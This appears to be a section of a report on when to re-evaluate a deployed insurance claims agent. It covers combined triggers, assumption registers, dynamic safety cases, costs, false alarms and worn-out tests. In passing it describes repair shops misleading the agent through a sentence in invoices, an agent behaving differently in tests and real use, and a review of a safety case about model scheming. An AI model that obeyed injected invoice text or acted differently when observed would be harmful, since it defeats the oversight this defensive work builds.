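The person who sorts the news should not be the one who would have to switch the system off, since that person could easily decide that an awkward finding applies to somebody else's model. Sorting can also miss news that threatens an assumption nobody wrote down. Anthropic's February report didn't mention the contractors' platforms, so news about those platforms would have matched nothing in it. If an item worries the engineer and she can't find the assumption it threatens, the memo has probably left one out.

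## How can the triggers be combined for one deployed agent?

No single trigger would have revealed all the faults that the claims agent has developed. The table estimates how long each trigger would take to reveal each of seven risks. It assumes a full review every four months, which is close to the cheapest interval worked out earlier. It also assumes that reviewers always notice a broken filter. In each review, they are assumed to have a 50% chance of noticing duplicate payments, careless checking or an outdated rule, and a 20% chance of noticing the undervalued cars or the repair shops' sentence.

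| Latent risk | Failure | Calendar | Update | Drift | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter on customers' files breaks | After a leak | 2 months | Same day, if an update broke it and staff retest it | No | No |
| A new hosted model pays duplicates | 70 years | 6 months | Days, if staff detect the new model and test for duplicates | 2 weeks, if staff count refused duplicates | No |
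| Handlers approve without checking | After a bad payment comes to light | 6 months | No | 2 weeks, if staff time the checks | No |
| A court changes the rule on water damage | 1 year | 6 months | No | No | 2 weeks, if a lawyer reads new rulings monthly |
| Repair shops mislead the agent with a sentence | Almost never | 18 months | No | No | Days after publication; never if it stays secret |
| The agent undervalues older cars | Almost never | 20 months | No | No | Only if someone finds the same error elsewhere |
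| The agent misbehaves in a condition no test includes | When the condition occurs | No | No | No | Only if it happens to a similar agent first |

Catching the undervalued cars depends almost entirely on scheduled re-evaluation, and on reviewers not reusing the January answers. No trigger reliably reveals a sentence that the repair shops keep secret, or reveals the last risk before it does harm. The insurer can only limit the damage from these two, for example with the $2,000 cap on payments, which works whatever the reason for a bad payment.

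Several triggers in the table depend on the agent's log, so a setting that switched off the log would disable them all at once. Anthropic's contractor platforms lost both their filter and their logging in this way.

### Writing down what would end the approval

The insurer can start by turning each reason for approval in its four-page memo into a claim that evidence could contradict. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register for this purpose. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date, a record of the exact configuration tested and a list of what it depends on, so a change cancels only the evidence that depends on what changed. Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent and says nobody has yet validated the method's new parts empirically.

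*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for banks and other financial firms. A firm's claim about an agent lapses after a fixed period or after a material change, whichever comes first. The firm also lists in advance what would void the claim. For instance, the claim that people supervise the agent is void if approval logs show that they accept whatever it recommends. The insurer's claim of supervision would be void under this rule, because its handlers sign within seconds.

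According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), aviation engineers requalify a software tool only if a change affects the link between the tool's output and what the certification relies on.

| Assumption in the memo | Sign that it has failed | Longest time without a check | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host runs the model that the insurer tested | A notice from the host, or a lasting shift in the daily test of its answers | 1 day | Lead engineer |
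| The agent refuses duplicate claims | Two or fewer such refusals in a week | 1 week | Lead engineer |
| The payment limit and file filter work | A fictitious claim or request gets through | 1 week | Security manager |
| Handlers check payments above $2,000 | A typical check takes under a minute, or handlers miss three of ten planted errors | 1 month | Internal auditor |
| The policy documents match the law | A relevant ruling, or a wrong refusal in the lawyer's sample | 1 month for rulings, 3 months for the sample | In-house lawyer |
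| The agent ignores instructions in invoices | None | 1 month | Security manager |
| The January answers were right | None | 3 months | Internal auditor |
| The agent behaves the same in tests and in real use | None | 1 year | Internal auditor |

The agent normally refuses about nine duplicates a week, so a week with two or fewer would occur by chance only about once in four years. To test the handlers, the auditor adds ten files a month in which the agent's recommendation is deliberately wrong. The handlers know such files exist but not which ones they are, and the payment tool blocks payment on them.

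Problems that give no visible sign need scheduled checks. The security manager tries new attacks on a copy of the agent every month. An outside valuer prices 100 older cars each quarter without seeing the agent's figures. If the differences between the two valuations have a standard deviation of $500, the average difference has a standard error of $50, so an average gap of $200 is easy to detect. The interval formula gives a two-month interval for this check if such an error arises once in ten years, but a three-month interval costs only about 11% more.

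Each row needs one named person and a deputy. If a sign appears, that person must either start a check or sign a note explaining why not, so that a decision not to check is also recorded.

### Dynamic safety cases

In a *dynamic safety case*, engineers link each monitored indicator to the claim it supports, and software raises or lowers the stated confidence in that claim as measurements come in. Herd and Heinemann (2026) tried a version of this on software that detects traffic cones around roadworks, in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They credit the idea to a 2015 paper by Denney and colleagues.

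Their method divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. If r observations support a claim and s contradict it, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). If the insurer's handlers catch all ten planted errors in a month, belief that they check properly is 10/12, or 0.83, and uncertainty is 0.17. If they catch only seven, belief is 0.58 and disbelief is 0.25.

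The method then merges these figures with the earlier ones. A month without violations raises confidence gradually. A violation moves some belief directly to disbelief, a penalty absent from ordinary Bayesian updating. Herd and Heinemann chose this penalty because they valued a quick response to danger over an exact probability.

The cone detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing. In a driving simulator, confidence in it dropped when it missed several cones and recovered slowly. A short night drive provided too little evidence to remove all the uncertainty.

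This demonstration is encouraging, but the simulator has the exact position of every cone, so the monitor can always detect when the detector has missed one. The insurer has no such list of right answers. If its staff graded refusals by the law as it stood in January, they would find no violations after the court ruling, and the calculated confidence in the agent would keep rising. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty automatically when no new evidence arrives, but that wouldn't help here, because new but misleading evidence would arrive every month.

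The thresholds may also need extensive tuning in real use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* adds further monitors to establish confidence in the indicators themselves. For the insurer, one of these monitors could be a count of the times the daily model test actually ran.

Other critics doubt the written argument more than the arithmetic. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only rubber-stamps a decision. They also discuss Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Live confidence figures could make this problem worse, since a figure such as 0.83 looks more objective than the guesses behind it.

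Even a carefully argued safety case may not specify when it stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The argument extends to immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers found no measurable condition tied to that limit. During that time, the developer would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument relies on. The reviewers recommend that every safety case state what would trigger a reassessment and under what conditions the case no longer holds.

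### A cheap check before a full evaluation

Suppose the signs in the insurer's table produce 24 alarms a year, but a real fault arises only once every two years. Responding to each alarm with a $50,000 evaluation would cost $1.2 million a year. The insurer should first run a two-day check that costs about $1,000. If the alarm concerns duplicate claims, for example, an engineer could submit 20 of them to a copy of the agent and see how many it pays. If such checks catch every real fault but wrongly fail a healthy agent 2% of the time, the 24 alarms will lead to about one full evaluation a year, and about half of those evaluations will find a real fault.

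Several recent proposals take this approach. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) recommends a fixed evaluation budget, with a reduced set of tests for minor edits and the full set for critical changes. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which covers agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, suggests using past results to choose a small set of targets that would lead to much the same conclusions as the full set. It warns that the small set can't replace periodic full tests and may go out of date.

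A passed check shouldn't be enough to close an alarm. If the agent catches all 20 test duplicates but has refused none in real use for a week, the engineer still needs to find out why. The test duplicates may have been too obvious, or a supplier may have changed how the log labels refusals. If the engineer can't explain the lack of refusals within another week, the insurer should go ahead with the full evaluation.

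### What the combination costs

The estimates below assume that staff time costs $100 an hour.

| Part of the combination | Assumed work | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily and weekly tests and counts | 1.5 hours a week | $8,000 |
| Planted errors for handlers | Ten a month, an hour each | $12,000 |
| New attacks and findings | 100 items to sort and ten to try each month | $70,000 |
| Legal checks | Two hours of rulings a month, 100 refusals a quarter | $22,000 |
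| Independent car valuations | 100 a quarter at $30 each | $12,000 |
| Cheap checks after alarms | 24 at $1,000 | $24,000 |
| Full evaluation after a failed check | One | $50,000 |
| Scheduled full review | One | $50,000 |
| Total | | $248,000 |

With the triggers combined, a broken filter lasts half a week on average. The duplicates, careless checking and outdated rule each last about two weeks, and the undervaluing of cars lasts three months. If each monthly round of attacks has a 10% chance of finding the repair shops' sentence, finding it takes 9.5 months on average. The comparison assumes that these six faults are equally likely, that one arises every two years, and that an undetected fault does $2 million of harm a year. It leaves out the untested condition, which neither approach would find.

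| | Three full reviews a year | Five full reviews a year | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews and checks | $150,000 | $250,000 | $248,000 |
| Mean detection delay | 9.7 months | 5.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Expected harm per year | $806,000 | $483,000 | $196,000 |
| Total per year | $956,000 | $733,000 | $444,000 |

The combination therefore finds faults more than twice as fast as a calendar with the same budget. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds despite fairly large errors in them. Even if all the combination's delays doubled, its total would be about $640,000. About two-thirds of the remaining delay comes from the repair shops' sentence, so better methods would help most there.

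Real figures for such programmes are scarce. The firm studied in *Reliability of AI Agents*, whose agent conducts job interviews by video, paid its human raters $7,806 a month, or about $94,000 a year, not counting engineers' time. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats an estimate that evaluation can easily take 10% to 15% of an organisation's spending on running language models. If the claims agent costs 50 cents a case to run, that share would be $12,000 to $18,000 a year, so the insurer would spend far more on people than on computing.

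### How long an evaluation stays useful

Several authors would replace fixed intervals with an estimate of how quickly evidence goes out of date, which *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls "evidence decay". *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests that an approval might last years for a stable classifier in stable conditions, but only weeks for an agent in a shifting market.

*Reliability of AI Agents* measures this for the interviewing agent. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its real interviews between March and August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. The researchers estimated how much the agent's quality changed for reasons the firm's release log didn't explain. The typical change in one week was 0.086 standard deviations of the score. Random changes accumulate with the square root of time, so the typical change over five weeks is 0.086 × √5, or about 0.19. Including the uncertainty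 left over from the last evaluation, the figure is 0.20, as large as the biggest change the researchers saw around any release. After five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened.

The plausible range is wide, from one week to 21, because there were only 14 batches and the quality changed in a few jumps. Other operators shouldn't copy the five-week figure, but any that score their agents regularly can use the same method to calculate their own.

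A change of reviewers can distort the agent's measured performance. In the same data, a second reviewer, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first, so the raw average stayed flat while the agent, after adjustment, improved by 0.53. If a stricter lawyer takes over the insurer's sample of refusals, the error rate will appear to jump. The insurer can avoid this by having both lawyers read some of the same refusals. It should take the same precaution when it replaces an AI model that grades the agent's work.

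Faster evaluation also has little value if repairs can't keep up. The interviewing firm received new scores about every two weeks but released changes to the agent's behaviour only three times in five months. *Reliability of AI Agents* proves that evaluation doesn't reduce losses if its findings can't affect what gets repaired. An insurer that takes two months to fix a fault should probably hire another engineer before it pays for weekly full reviews.

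### Whether to keep the agent running

After an alarm, the insurer must decide what the agent may do until the check is complete. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) proposes that an agent should have fewer permissions when the evidence for its safety weakens, and may regain them when the evidence recovers. The paper presents this as a research question, not a tested system, but the insurer could apply the idea by hand.

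When the court ruling appears, for example, the agent can continue with everything except refusing water-damage claims. If it refuses 200 of these a month and the correction takes two weeks, handlers must review 100 refusals, which costs about $5,000. If the file filter fails its weekly test, the agent should immediately lose the ability to send files, because nobody can undo a leak. The agent needs no restrictions while somebody investigates unreadable letters.

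Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if an update caused the fault and the host still offers the old model. It would stop the duplicate payments, but it wouldn't fix the undervaluing of older cars or the use of the old rule on water damage, because every earlier version of the agent has those faults too. A gradual release makes rollback less important because the fault reaches fewer customers.

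Restrictions meant as precautions can create problems of their own. At the January mix of claims, lowering the payment limit from $2,000 to $500 would raise the handlers' checks from 4,000 to 10,000 a month. They would have less time for each one, and careless checking is already one of the insurer's risks.

The response to an alarm also affects whether people raise one. If every alarm stopped the agent for two days, handlers would have to decide roughly 1,300 claims themselves, which would cost about $22,000 at ten minutes per claim. An engineer who noticed something odd would know that the alarm was probably false and that colleagues would have to do the extra work. Nobody seems to have measured how much this discourages people who operate AI systems from raising alarms, but Anthropic's old policy gave the company a similar reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold.

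The insurer can make alarms easy to raise by letting anyone start the two-day check and leaving the agent unrestricted during it unless the possible harm is irreversible. Someone else then decides whether to limit the agent. Barrett and colleagues similarly distinguish the people who examine alerts from those with the authority to block actions or take a system offline. If the people with that authority ignore an alarm, the record will at least show that someone raised it.

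### Too many false alarms

With 24 alarms a year and one real fault every two years, 47 alarms in 48 are false. People who investigate alarms like these soon expect to find nothing, and they look less carefully. Barrett and colleagues list *alert fatigue* among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight, but they don't measure how quickly it develops.

One remedy is to wait for more evidence. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations. For the duplicates, waiting an extra week would mean about nine more wrong payments, which is reasonable in exchange for fewer interruptions. For the file filter, the insurer shouldn't wait at all.

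It can also plant one fault a month in the copy of the agent that staff use for checks, and raise an alarm for each. Staff would then get 36 alarms a year, and about one in three would point to a fault. This adds $12,000 in checks but gives staff a reason to investigate each alarm properly.

### Who sets the thresholds

The head of claims, whose department pays for the reviews and benefits from the agent's savings, could set the alarm to go off when a typical handler's check takes less than five seconds, instead of less than a minute. It would then almost never go off. A vague threshold has the same effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for more detail from a developer that promises to update its safety cases if monitoring makes this necessary but doesn't explain what would count as necessary.

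Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how anyone can trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur. Hsu and colleagues answer with three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, a firm compiles evidence for its claim about an agent. At the next, the firm tests the agent in the setting where the agent works. At the highest, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. The insurer could reserve outside testing for the file filter and the car valuations, where its own staff would have the most difficulty repairing harm or the least reason to look for it.

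In the thorough outside review that Barrett and colleagues describe, six people each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case, or roughly four person-months. A single round of that size would cost about $64,000 at the insurer's rates. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they recommend that each reviewer form a view before hearing anyone else's. Even an internal auditor could easily adopt both practices. But an outside reviewer won't be very independent if the head of claims chooses them and can decline to rehire them.

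Random audits are a safeguard that takes less work. Suppose staff close 24 alarms a year, six of them wrongly. An auditor who re-examines five of the 24 at random has about an 80% chance of picking at least one of those six. Staff don't know in advance which alarms the auditor will choose, so they have a reason to handle each one properly.

### Tests that wear out

A test becomes less informative the more often the insurer uses it. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the agent's instructions on the same 1,000 claims. If every version is really 97% accurate and their errors are independent, the best will score about 98% by luck. The engineers will choose that version and report an improvement that doesn't exist. They may also correct the agent's errors on those claims without fixing the cause.

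The insurer has an advantage over the makers of public benchmarks because it receives 20,000 new claims every month. The internal auditor could set aside 300 of them for each full review and keep them from the engineers until the agent has answered. The engineers can then use those claims for practice, and the auditor picks new ones for the next review. Working out the right answers takes half an hour per claim, or 150 hours in total, which accounts for $15,000 of the $50,000 that a full review costs. The graders should use current law and market prices, and they should settle on their answers before seeing the agent's decisions.

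*Evaluation Cards* asks test makers to name who maintains a test and to plan for its retirement. The insurer could do the same for its own tests, for instance by retiring any set of claims once the agent has scored above 99% on it twice.

A fresh set of claims still won't reveal a problem that the graders' form has no place to record. When the interviewing agent's developers tested changes in a pre-release version, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, but their scores on the nine-part technical checklist barely changed. The form should therefore have a blank line where the lawyer who reads the insurer's refusals can note anything that seems wrong, even if she can't say which rule it breaks.
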